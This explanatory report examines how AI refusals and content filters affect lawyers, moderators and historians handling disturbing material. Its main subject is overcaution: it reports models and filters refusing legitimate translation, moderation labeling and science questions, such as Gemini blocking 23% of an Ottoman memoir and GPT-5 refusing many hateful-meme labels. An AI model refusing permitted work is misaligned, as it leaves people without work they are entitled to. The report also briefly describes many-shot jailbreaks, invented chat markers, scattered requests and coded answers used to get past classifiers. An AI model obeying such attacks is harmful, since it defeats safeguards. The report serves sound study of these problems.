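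Another defense targets the special markers that chat models use to separate the user's words from the assistant's. If a provider strips these markers from whatever the user sends, invented replies look less like the model's own. Ackerman and Panickssery found that stripping alone raised the share of appropriate replies from 54–79% to 99–100% on three sets of harmful questions. On a fourth set, where the attack tried to make the model insult the user, it rose only from 3–4% to 27–46%. Attackers can invent substitute markers, and the researchers suspect that larger models would understand the substitutes better than Llama did.

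Most chat logs would still show who said what, because they identify speakers by name and the provider strips only its own markers. But raw logs from a chatbot may contain those markers. Without them, the model might not be able to tell whether the user or the chatbot first suggested something dangerous, which could be the central question in the lawyer's case. A broader filter that removed anything resembling a speaker label would damage ordinary logs too. The provider makes the change after the upload, so the lawyer's own copy still looks complete. The lawyer could quickly check for missing markers by asking the model who sent a few messages whose senders are already known.

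### Classifiers on the input and output

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, including many-shot ones. The researchers wrote lists of permitted and forbidden content, had a model generate training examples from them, and trained two classifiers on the examples. One classifier checks the input, and the other estimates after each token of the answer how likely the full answer is to be harmful, stopping it if the estimate passes a threshold.

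An early version of the classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it. Some methods had some success, but many-shot jailbreaking was not one of them. However, this version was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers, and increased refusals on 5,000 ordinary conversations by only 0.38 percentage points.

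Anthropic then found that attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking input, or have the model answer in coded language. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that evaluates the answer together with the input. A first check that uses little compute runs on every exchange, and a classifier that uses more compute examines the suspicious ones. In a month of traffic, the first check passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, but the system as a whole flagged only 0.05%, so the second stage cleared roughly 99% of the exchanges it examined.

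The first check also averages its scores over neighboring tokens, so one alarming word should not be enough to trigger it. This helps a historian whose source mentions a poison in passing, but it does not help much with a translation of several pages about making the poison, because the score would stay high throughout. Once the system flags an answer, it blocks everything that follows, so a translation flagged on page 12 would stop there even if the remaining pages were harmless.

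Both papers concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier trained on those subjects is unlikely to flag racist posts or threatening emails. Moderators and lawyers are more likely to encounter cloud platforms' filters for hate and violence, and Anthropic's figures don't measure how often those filters make mistakes.

### Published refusal rates

| System | Material | Published rate |
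|---|---|---|
| Early Constitutional Classifiers | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused |
| Later version, chemical weapons | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Later version, chemical weapons | Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 1.50% false positives |
| Later version, chemical weapons | Chemistry questions from GPQA, a harder science benchmark | 26.05% false positives |
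| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, December 2025 | 0.05% flagged |
| Fable 5 safeguards at launch | Early user sessions | Under 5% rerouted to a weaker model |

None of these rates was measured on long documents full of harmful material. Production traffic presumably included some, but Anthropic did not report a separate rate for them. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their classifiers' thresholds on a public collection of chats, and when they tested the first check, which uses little compute, they cut every conversation to at most 20,000 tokens. The production traffic rates also include correct refusals, so they aren't strictly false-refusal rates.

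The same classifiers wrongly flagged about one in 67 of the easier chemistry questions and about one in four of the harder ones. An average error rate would therefore understate how often they wrongly flag questions from someone who works on difficult chemistry every day.

Fable 5 showed the same pattern on a larger scale. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions involved no rerouting. But according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Evaluators running a test of long tasks reported that the model refused about 35% of them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Fable 5 was also downgrading the question "What is protein?" the day after its launch,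 though it soon answered normally.

Anthropic has since made the safeguards more precise, but has given few numbers. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. By September 2026, Anthropic had listed biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. Cybersecurity was not on that list, which suggests that the security analyst still has more trouble than most.

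The closest measurement to this problem is in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025). They gave models a question with three, five or seven passages, some of them harmful, and told the models to answer from the passages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while a small Qwen model refused 4.7%. In a Llama model, mixing harmful passages with harmless ones could double the refusal rate, and going from three passages to seven increased refusals by roughly 20–25%. Chemistry caused the most refusals, followed by medicine and law.

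These figures suggest that harmful text in a file can cause refusals even when the question is innocent, and that how often this happens depends heavily on the model. But the inputs were tiny compared with a lawyer's file, and the instructions may have inflated the rates. If every passage was harmful, perhaps none contained the answer to the harmless question, and a grader could have mistaken a reply saying so for a refusal.

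### How small error rates stop many files

A filter that rarely flags harmless passages can still block many long harmless files. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless passages, each flag is independent of the others, and one flag blocks the whole file. A harmless file of 1,000 passages then has a 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, chance of getting through, and about a 63% chance of being blocked.

In practice, flags are unlikely to be independent. Passages about the same massacre use similar words, so a filter that flags one will probably flag its neighbors, as happened with one Ottoman memoir. Suppose the passages come in groups of ten and the filter always flags a whole group or none of it. The average passage still has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, but the file has only 100 independent chances of a flag, so its risk of getting at least one falls from 63% to about 10%.

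These users fare worse when false flags cluster in certain files. Suppose 10% of files are about disturbing subjects, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of their passages and none in the other files. The average is still 0.1% per passage, and only about 10% of files now fail, down from 63%. But a disturbing file of 1,000 passages is almost certain to fail, so the moderator could lose nearly every file while most customers never see an error.

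When attacks are rare, a filter can block many more legitimate files than attacks, even if it seldom makes mistakes. If 100 of a million files are attacks, a filter that catches 95% of attacks stops 95 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 files, it blocks about 10,000 legitimate files, or roughly 105 for every attack it stops. At the 0.05% false-positive rate that Anthropic reported for ordinary traffic, it would block about 500 legitimate files, or five for every attack it stops, but nobody has shown that this rate holds for long files of harmful text.

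Whether blocking 10,000 files is acceptable depends on how harmful the attacks are and what happens to the blocked files. A provider might reasonably accept that many blocked files if one missed attack could help someone build a biological weapon. The argument is much weaker for insults or threats. A second check or a quick appeal would also reduce the harm to the 10,000 users, who would be delayed rather than denied the service.

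### Splitting a file into pieces

Users can reduce their losses by sending a file in pieces, so that a flag blocks only one piece. The calculation below assumes 1,000 passages, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged.

| How the user sends the file | Chance of at least one block | Average share of the file lost |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 63% | 63% |
| 20 requests of 50 passages | 63% | 4.9% |
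| 1,000 requests of one passage | 63% | 0.1% |

Splitting a file greatly reduces how much of it is lost to a block, though it doesn't make a block less likely. It helps less with disturbing files. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of passages independently, about 39% of 50-passage pieces would be blocked, and the user would need much smaller pieces. If the flags cluster, most pieces will get through, but the blocked ones may contain the chapter on a massacre that a historian most wanted to read.

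Smaller pieces might also reduce refusals by the model itself, since Maskey and colleagues found fewer refusals with three passages than with seven. But a piece can look worse alone than it did in the file. A threat is plainly evidence when it follows a court's cover sheet, but on its own it could have been written by the user. In Chu and colleagues' experiment with mixed texts, some filters also caught much more when they screened text in short pieces.

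The larger problem with splitting a file is that pieces lose context, such as the January email that explains a nickname used in March. It would help to start each piece with a short introduction that gives the source, the purpose of the work and a list of names and nicknames. Overlapping the pieces would keep a conversation from being cut off in the middle. Neither step lets the model notice connections between pieces that the user hasn't already found, so a question about the whole file still needs a final step that combines the results.

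How finely to split the material therefore depends on the task. The moderator can usually send posts in small groups, because each post needs its own label, though some replies make sense only with the posts they answer. The historian can translate chapter by chapter with a shared glossary. Splitting could harm the lawyer's work most, so the lawyer might do better to send whole files first and split only those that fail. Resending blocked material can also cost money. Anthropic charges for some requests that its Fable classifiers block before any answer begins, including those flagged for biology, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

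### Testing a model on one's own documents

The published rates come from other material, so users have to measure their own. AWS says testing on representative data is the only reliable way to find out whether a model suits a task. It recommends measuring the completion rate, the kinds of content that cause refusals, and the quality and consistency of the output.

The sample should include the worst material as well as typical material, in files as long as the real ones. Length can change when a model refuses as well as whether it does. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested models on harmful multi-step tasks, accompanied by long stretches of irrelevant text. With longer inputs, a larger share of refusals came after the model had started work, especially with Grok 4 Fast. If legitimate tasks follow the same pattern, a test on the first few pages of a folder would miss a refusal that comes halfway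 through. The sample also has to be fairly large, because even if a model completes all of 300 randomly chosen documents, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

Measuring completion rate by searching outputs for phrases such as "I cannot" misses many refusals. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that 97.9% of the responses flagged by such a search were refusals, but the search caught only 57.5% of all refusals. Some models declined without using a standard phrase, for example by objecting that a request perpetuated a stereotype. The researchers had altered the models' internal workings, sometimes so heavily that the models produced gibberish, so a search may do better on ordinary outputs.

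The opposite mistake, counting a real answer as a refusal, is likely when the documents contain refusal phrases. A translated letter, for example, may well include the words "I cannot." *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes a hand check of 67 responses that a search had flagged. All 54 that began with a refusal phrase were refusals, while four others were real answers with a refusal phrase in the middle. Searching the opening words and reading a sample of the remaining outputs should catch most errors of both kinds.

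A second model can count the refusals, but it may refuse too. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), the grading model declined to assess 34 of 800 harmful requests and responses, and the researchers had to label those themselves. Counting the grader's refusals separately avoids mistaking them for refusals by the model under test.

An overall refusal rate can hide the fact that a model handles insults well but refuses most threats. The moderator should therefore count refusals separately for each type of abuse, and for each language if the posts are multilingual. How the moderator scores refusals also matters. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test of three Claude models that screened genetic sequences for toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the harmless sequences, Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and Sonnet 5 refused 37.6%. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 also refused more than three quarters of the toxins. Leaving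 refusals out, instead of counting them as warnings, changed the measured detection rate about tenfold.

For the moderator, the refused posts may similarly be the worst ones. A score based only on the posts the model labeled would then measure how well it labels mild abuse. Counting every refusal as a correct detection would be just as misleading, since the model never labeled those posts. It is safer to report correct labels, wrong labels and refusals separately.

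A completed output can still omit passages without any notice, and neither a search for refusals nor a second model will reliably find the gaps. One way to check is to choose 50 important passages before the test, including some of the most disturbing, and have a person look for each one in the output. A historian could check that every call to violence in a pamphlet is still in the translation and just as strong. A lawyer could check that a summary mentions every threat already known to be in the file. This takes far less reading than comparing every page.

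Dai and colleagues found that models can refuse a text on one attempt and accept it on the next, so a single run can overstate or understate the failure rate. Running part of the sample several times, and again with slightly different instructions, shows how much of the failure rate is due to chance. If a second attempt usually succeeds, automatic retries may be enough, but if the same documents fail every time, the user needs a different model, different filter settings or a person to read them.

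This test is worth running on both whole files and files split into pieces, since the two can fail in different ways. Keeping the sample lets the user repeat the test later, which AWS recommends because providers update their models and policies. Fable 5's trouble with protein went away within days, but an update could also cause problems with a document that works today.

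## Labeling abuse for online platforms

Online platforms employ trust-and-safety teams to enforce their rules. When a user reports a post, a reviewer checks it against the platform's written policy, decides whether it breaks a rule, and notes which one and why. Large platforms need this done for far more posts than people can read. A model can do the same review if it receives both the policy and the post. For a post that says "I know where you park," it might return the label "threat" and a sentence explaining that the writer is hinting at a way to find the target. The explanation lets a reviewer catch a bad decision quickly and gives the platform an answer if the user appeals.

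Platforms also want to spare reviewers from reading some of this material. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, describe moderation as generally low-paid and emotionally disturbing work, done by contract and gig workers who spend their days on violent and sexual material. They take this description from earlier research and did not test whether models reduce the exposure. A model that clears the routine posts could even concentrate the exposure, because reviewers would see mostly the worst ones. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, give a similar warning about methods that select likely toxic comments for human raters. A person also has to read any post that a model refuses to label.

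### GPT-5 and hateful memes

In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), Sun, Zheng and colleagues asked nine models to label 1,178 posts that combined an image with text. The possible labels were "not hateful" and five kinds of hate, such as racist or sexist. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, refused to label 261 of them (22%). None of the other eight models refused more than four, and the smaller GPT-5 mini refused none, so the cause seems specific to GPT-5.

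The researchers had labeled each post's text, its image and the two combined separately, so GPT-5's refusals can be broken down by type of post. It refused only one of about 360 posts in which nothing was hateful. It refused about two thirds of the posts whose text and image each looked hateful but which weren't hateful as a whole, as in some satire. It also refused about a third of the posts whose text and image were harmless separately but hateful together, so slurs and hateful symbols can't explain every refusal. Overall, GPT-5 refused 33% of the hateful posts and 15% of the others. If a platform sent the refused posts to its reviewers, 58% of the posts they received would be hateful, compared with 39% of the full set.

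Sun and colleagues then recast the task as a trial. One model, the prosecutor, lists up to three signs of hate in the post, and a defender tries to rebut them. GPT-5 acts as the judge and decides based on the post and both arguments. In this role it refused only 77 posts, or 6.5%. The researchers attribute this to GPT-5 now assessing evidence, which is further removed from producing hate speech.

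But besides changing the wording of the task, the trial gave GPT-5 an analysis that another model had already done, because a Qwen model wrote both arguments. A platform that only reworded its instructions might gain less. The trial's method also takes several model calls for each post. For the five models that had refused nothing, it introduced six failures, probably because the service running the Qwen model rejected six of the posts.

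Sun and colleagues calculated accuracy only on the posts that a model labeled, which makes GPT-5 look better than it would if refusals counted. It got 80.5% of those posts right, compared with 74.4% for the older GPT-4o. But GPT-4o refused nothing, so its percentage works out to 876 correct labels, compared with 738 for GPT-5. With the trial, GPT-5 reached 957.

### Rewriting hateful posts

A platform can suggest milder wording for a post instead of removing it. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to detoxify about 47,000 toxic English posts while preserving their meaning. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% across models and datasets. These figures include answers that rewrote the post but added moral commentary, so outright refusals were rarer. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones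 could behave quite differently.

To find out which targets of hate the refusals affected most, the researchers calculated a ratio for each group:

$$R = \frac{\text{the group's share of refused posts}}{\text{the group's share of all posts}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that models refused posts targeting that group more often than average. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but only 0.81 for gender and sex. A model that refuses 10% of all posts would refuse roughly 16% of those that target people for their nationality, so a platform relying on it would get the least help with this kind of abuse.

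Masking profanity probably wouldn't solve the problem. In one dataset only about 20% of the refused posts contained swear words, and in the other two 50–60% did. Refusals were less common in most of the other languages that Im and colleagues tested. When they translated English posts into Chinese, had the model rewrite them and translated the results back, refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. Translating the posts takes little extra work, but each translation could change their meaning.

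Content filters can be uneven too. Proebsting and colleagues audited five moderation services and found that they wrongly flagged text about most identity groups more often than other text. The services were more likely to flag text about disability for self-harm or health, and text about non-Christian groups for violence or hate.

### Counting refusals as hate

In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) got usable results for 487 memes, 144 of which the model declined to label. They attribute this to separate filters on text and images, but replies such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that" could also be refusals by the model itself. For their overall evaluation, they counted all 144 as "hateful," assuming that the safeguards react to hateful content. However, the model had also declined to label a neutral photo of a Pride parade and a popular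 joke format with a picture of Leonardo DiCaprio.

According to its heading, their table of right and wrong labels excludes the refusals. But the entries add up to 487, so the table appears to include them. In that case, the model did not assign 144 of the table's 217 "hateful" labels.

The assumption has some basis, since GPT-5 refused hateful posts about twice as often as others, but it works badly when hateful posts are a small minority. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and a model refuses to label 30 of those and 135 of the 900 harmless ones, which are roughly GPT-5's refusal rates. Of the posts it labels, it correctly flags 60 of the 70 hateful ones and wrongly flags 45 of the 765 harmless ones.

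| How the evaluator counts refusals | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 60 of 70 (86%) | 45 of 765 (6%) | 60 of 105 (57%) |
| As "hateful" | 90 of 100 (90%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 90 of 270 (33%) |
| As "not hateful" | 60 of 100 (60%) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 60 of 105 (57%) |

The model gives the same answers in every row. Counting refusals as hate makes the model look slightly better at catching hateful posts, but more than triples its false-flag rate. Leaving refusals out makes it look best overall, but 165 posts still need a decision.

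The choice has worse effects on a live platform than in a study. A platform that removed every post the model refused to label would take down 135 harmless posts that neither a model nor a person had judged. If GPT-5's pattern is typical, many of them would be satire or posts that quote abuse to condemn it.

### Wrong labels on ordinary comments

In the meme test, GPT-5 refused more often (261 times) than it gave a wrong label (179 times). Yue and Vance found a very different balance in comments from news sites. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million comments and Claude Sonnet 5.5 label a sample of about 60,000, then compared the labels with the majority view of crowd raters, who considered about 7.6% of the comments toxic. These figures are calculated from the published rates:

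| Per 1,000 comments | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments missed | 27 | 19 |
| Non-toxic comments wrongly flagged | 174 | 215 |
| Unusable answers | About 0.1 | About 0.8 |

Even if all of Haiku's unusable answers were refusals, it gave more than a thousand wrong labels for every refusal. Many unusable answers probably weren't refusals. Most of Sonnet's, for example, began with an explanation and reached the length limit before giving a label.

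Many of the false flags come from Haiku's tendency to treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" or a related form, and 51% of those that contained four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you."

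The raters may have missed some rudeness, but that can't explain much of the pattern. Among comments that no rater objected to, Haiku still flagged 43% of those with four or more such words. Showing it the comment that a reply was answering didn't help either, as it then flagged 27.5% of the non-toxic replies. This is awkward for moderators because threats and heated but legitimate arguments both use "you" a lot.

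The two studies used different models and different material, so their results can't be combined into a single ratio of refusals to errors. News comments are mostly mild, while many of the memes contained slurs or hateful images. For a platform that runs Claude on ordinary comments, false flags are by far a larger problem than refusals. Refusals matter more when the posts are severe and the model refuses as readily as GPT-5 did.

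### Models that read the platform's own policy

To build a conventional moderation classifier, developers label thousands of examples according to a policy and train the classifier to reproduce those labels, so changing the policy requires retraining. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that take the policy as part of the input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it gives a verdict. The developer can read that reasoning. A gaming forum could write a rule about discussing cheats, try it on some posts, and reword it without retraining the model. The models handle only text, so they can't judge the image in a meme.

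OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6%, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode 43.2%. On two public datasets, the larger model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%. The F1 score combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI doesn't report how often the models refuse to label a text.

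OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform a reasoning model, and that reasoning about every post takes a lot of time and computing power. For some subjects, its own systems first use small, fast classifiers to find the relevant content, then apply the reasoning model only to that content. The model's written reasoning can also contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy, so a reviewer who plans to quote the model's reason to a user should first check that the policy supports it.

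*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply longer policies. The benchmark, largely from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, contains 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. Each comes with three versions of a policy, averaging about 20 rules, and the model has to list every rule the conversation breaks. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 systems tested, but its success depended heavily on the kind of policy.

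| Policy | Exactly the right rules named |
|---|---|
| Each rule applies independently | 54.0% |
| Some rules add exceptions or conditions | 35.3% |
| The same structure, rewritten with invented concepts | 12.9% |

This scoring is strict, since a model that finds four of five broken rules gets no credit. A platform that only needs to know whether a post breaks any rule would probably see better results. The drop from 54.0% to 35.3% is still a concern, because platform policies need exceptions for things like news reporting and quoted abuse. A model that misses the exception for quoted abuse will flag a victim who posts a screenshot of a threat.

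### Long threads

In a long thread, one abusive message may sit among thousands of ordinary words. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 moderation systems, counting strict and loose settings separately, on unsafe texts placed inside harmless Wikipedia passages. As the total length grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of unsafe texts they detected fell by an average of 50 percentage points. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model held up best, with its detection rate falling from 83.7% to 68.9%, but it also wrongly flagged about a fifth of the safe texts, whatever their length.

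Dilution explains most of the decline. When the researchers filled the same space with copies of the unsafe text, average detection fell by only about 18 points. Checking a long text in pieces makes the unsafe part a larger share of the piece that contains it. Doing this and adjusting the settings to the length of the text improved the average result of six systems by 22%. But Wikipedia articles are unlike the rest of a heated argument, so the figures for real threads could be better or worse.

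Each piece has to be long enough to show the context of its messages. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) groups messages from the gaming platform into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines each, because a message can be innocent in one exchange and part of grooming in another. Keeping conversations to that length also makes models less likely to miss material in the middle of a long input. OpenAI's general-purpose open-weight model gpt-oss-120b labeled 5,208 of the conversations "absolutely unsafe." Grooming that unfolds over weeks would still be spread across many pieces.

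Developers have begun to test moderation models separately on long documents. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a moderation model and a test set of 282 long items, including message threads and incident reports, each up to 32,000 tokens long. A set that small can expose a serious weakness, but it can't give precise error rates for each type of abuse.

### What platforms have adopted

There is more public evidence of testing than of deployment. OpenAI names the chat platform Discord and the company SafetyKit among the early testers of gpt-oss-safeguard, but this doesn't show that either uses it on live posts. The best-documented deployment is OpenAI's own internal model, Safety Reasoner, which works in the same way. It checks the output of OpenAI's image generator and its video model, Sora 2, and blocks unsafe results as they are produced. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as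 16% of total computing power. A social network would find it hard to devote that much computing power to checking every post, so it would probably also need a first filter that uses less.

Smaller platforms may get some of these tools through ROOST, a nonprofit with $27 million in funding. OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox founded it in February 2025, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. ROOST plans to offer shared moderation consoles, policy templates and test data. Because gpt-oss-safeguard is open-weight, a platform can also run it in-house.

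Google's Perspective API, an established tool that scores comments for toxicity, stopped accepting new users in February 2026 and shuts down at the end of the year. Replacing it with a general-purpose model could make labeling less accurate. Yue and Vance compared Haiku with Detoxify, a free classifier from 2020, after setting each to flag as many comments as the crowd raters had. Detoxify caught 54% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. Haiku, which rated a smaller sample on a scale from 0 to 100, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 5.2%.

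## Translating and summarizing historical sources

Historians often work with accounts of violence in languages that few people read. Ottoman Turkish, the written language of the Ottoman Empire, fell out of use after Turkey changed its alphabet in 1928, and even native Turkish speakers now struggle to understand it. Some scholars of the empire have started to use language models for first drafts of translations. In *LLMs for Translation*, Tekgürler (2025) tested this on a prisoner's memoir, and a content filter blocked nearly a quarter of the sentences.

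### An Ottoman prisoner's memoir

Osman Agha was an Ottoman soldier who spent 11 years as a prisoner of war in Austria and finished his memoir in 1724. The memoir describes battles, beatings, love affairs and an escape in disguise. Merve Tekgürler, a historian at Stanford University, took 755 Ottoman sentences with matching published English translations and sent them one at a time to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. On the first pass, 208 came back untranslated. A second attempt translated 34 of those, leaving 174, or 23% of all the sentences, untranslated.

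Google's filter rates each sentence for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Each category gets one score for the severity of the potential harm and another for confidence in the rating. This can lead to odd results, such as blocking a sentence in which Osman recalls Austrian officers shooting some of their own troops to stop them from robbing and murdering Muslims. The filter rated the sentence low in severity for both harassment and hate speech, but blocked it because its confidence was above 60%.

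Many sentences fell into several categories. The totals below are sums of Tekgürler's counts, so a sentence is counted once for each category it fell into.

| Category | Ottoman text (174 blocked) | German text (327 blocked) |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 130 (75%) | 184 (56%) |
| Hate speech | 58 (33%) | 74 (23%) |
| Sexually explicit | 50 (29%) | 138 (42%) |
| Dangerous content | 41 (24%) | 79 (24%) |

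The German column comes from a second experiment, which tested whether Gemini had blocked so much because it had seen little Ottoman Turkish. Tekgürler repeated the test with 1,699 sentences from a German translation of the same memoir. If an unfamiliar language were the main cause, most of the blocks should have disappeared, but 19% of the German sentences remained untranslated after two attempts.

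Where the blocks occurred in the book also suggests that the content caused them. Combined flags for hate speech, harassment and dangerous content were most common near the beginning, where Osman is captured, and near the end, where he escapes. Flags for sexual content clustered around his relationship with an Austrian noblewoman, while harassment flags appeared throughout the book.

Language still made some difference. Tekgürler calls the two sets of flags broadly similar, but three quarters of the Ottoman blocks involved harassment, compared with just over half of the German ones. The German text also divides the story into shorter sentences, so the 23% and 19% figures aren't strictly comparable. One block was clearly a language error. The blocked sentence, the only one flagged in all four categories, describes a beating, after which Osman's captors take him to a blacksmith's workshop to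 be shackled. The Ottoman word for "workshop" means "brothel" in modern Turkish, which probably explains why the filter rated the sentence as sexually explicit. The filter had kept the sentence from reaching Gemini, which correctly translated the word as "forge" when the filter was turned off.

Even with the adjustable filter off, Gemini wouldn't translate a passage in which a fifteen-year-old girl climbs into Osman's bed. Further tests showed that the combination of her age and the sexual content caused this. A provider has strong reasons to make that restriction permanent. But Gemini also failed to translate a one-sentence test statement in which a fifteen-year-old girl says she was sexually assaulted. A historian of wartime violence, or a lawyer with a victim's statement, would lose the most important sentence.

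### Where the 14% comes from

According to the abstract of Tekgürler's study, Gemini flagged between 14% and 23% of the manuscript, but the study's own experiments don't produce the lower figure. It probably comes from *Semantics of Empire*, an earlier course paper by Tekgürler in which Gemini left 86 of 628 sentences from the memoir untranslated, or 13.7%. A 2024 conference abstract, also called *Semantics of Empire*, lists the same translation scores under Gemini 1.0, so the course paper must have used that older model. The range therefore seems to combine results from two models and two selections of sentences, so it shouldn't be read as a margin of error around one result.

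The course paper also tested two other Ottoman works. Gemini failed to translate 9.7% of a manuscript from 1781 and 6.5% of a novel from 1875. Turning the filters off reduced the untranslated sentences in the memoir from 86 to 3, so filters that a user could adjust caused nearly all of the loss.

Standard measures of translation quality did not detect the problem. Tekgürler used BLEU, which scores a machine translation by how many words and phrases it shares with a human one. Gemini's scores were almost identical with the filters on (7.85) and off (7.84) because the calculation left out the blank translations. Someone choosing a model by its BLEU score would not have known that the version of the memoir translated with the filters on was missing one in seven sentences.

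### Newer models and other archives

Tekgürler later tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the memoir, and Claude scored highest. The published scores measure quality and don't show how many sentences each model blocked or refused. Nobody seems to have repeated the count of blocked sentences on a current model, so the 23% found for Gemini 1.5 Pro may be far from today's rate.

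Scattered evidence suggests that the problem outlasted that model. *TIM* (2025) describes a system that builds timelines of news events. Its developers also tried several reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on the same material, much of it politically sensitive. Many of the models refused or triggered the providers' filters, so the developers left their results out of the comparison. They don't say how often this happened. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reports that an update to Gemini appeared to break the settings that let developers loosen the filters, which disabled apps for survivors of sexual violence. A similar update could interrupt a historian's work partway through an archive.

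The best-known complaint about refusals comes from one user, David Althaus, who wrote on the forum LessWrong that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, constantly refused to work with texts about extremism. In his main example, Claude would not transcribe a screenshot of a book page explaining why Yigal Amir assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995. Claude had also refused to help with a passage from the Quran and to describe what happened at Tuol Sleng, the Khmer Rouge prison in Cambodia. Althaus eventually persuaded Claude to help each time, but found this so tiresome that he canceled his subscription.

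Another user replied that Claude had translated the same passage into Hebrew on the first try, after being told that the purpose was educational and that the requester rejected Amir's views. This doesn't prove that the explanation made the difference, because the task was different and used typed text instead of a screenshot. Copyright concerns could also have contributed to the original refusal, since the page came from a commercial e-book. The exchange is a reasonable basis for trying a short explanation at the start of a request, but it is weak evidence of how often Claude refused historians in general and no evidence of how current models behave.

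Large historical projects can also go smoothly. In *The Shape of Testimony*, Trainin, Keydar and Pinchevski (2026) used ChatGPT to analyze 1,668 interviews with Holocaust survivors, about 32 million words. They split each interview into question-and-answer exchanges, had the model give each exchange a short topic label, and then had it find the most common topics in each part of the interviews. The results included "Experiences in Auschwitz" and "Family Loss in the Holocaust," so the subject was evidently no obstacle. But writing a label of a few words is much less demanding than translating, because the model doesn't have to repeat anything graphic.

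No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured blocks or refusals on extremist archives, colonial records or racist newspapers. Racist newspapers might well lose a larger share of their sentences than Osman's memoir, which lost 23% even though it doesn't call for hatred of anyone. That is a guess, and historians who work with such collections will have to test their own samples.

### How missing passages distort a source

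A filter removes passages because of what they are about, so the remaining text gives a false picture of the whole. Losing 23% of the text at random would still leave a fair sample. In a hypothetical memoir of 1,000 sentences, 250 of which describe violence or abuse, a filter that blocks 200 of those and 30 of the others also removes 23% of the text.

| | Original | 23% lost at random | 23% lost to the filter |
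|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences left | 1,000 | 770 | 770 |
| Sentences about violence or abuse | 250 | About 193 | 50 |
| Share of the remaining text | 25% | 25% | 6.5% |

A historian who read only the filtered translation would conclude that violence was a minor theme of the memoir. Reading ten memoirs filtered the same way would make the historian more confident in that conclusion without correcting it.

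Filters also distort comparisons between sources, because they remove more from some than from others. In Tekgürler's course paper, the soldier's memoir lost about twice the share of its sentences that the novel did. A historian who pooled those translations to study Ottoman life would give too much weight to the novel and too little to the war.

Gaps can also change who seems responsible for what. Without the sentence about the Austrian officers, a reader loses evidence that troops murdered Muslims and that some of their commanders tried to stop it. In another blocked sentence, a speaker accuses a man of violating a young woman, who now fears she is pregnant. The filter rated this highly severe sexual content. Accounts of women's experiences of assault are already hard to find in sources written by men, and a filter that reacts this way would remove some of the few that survive.

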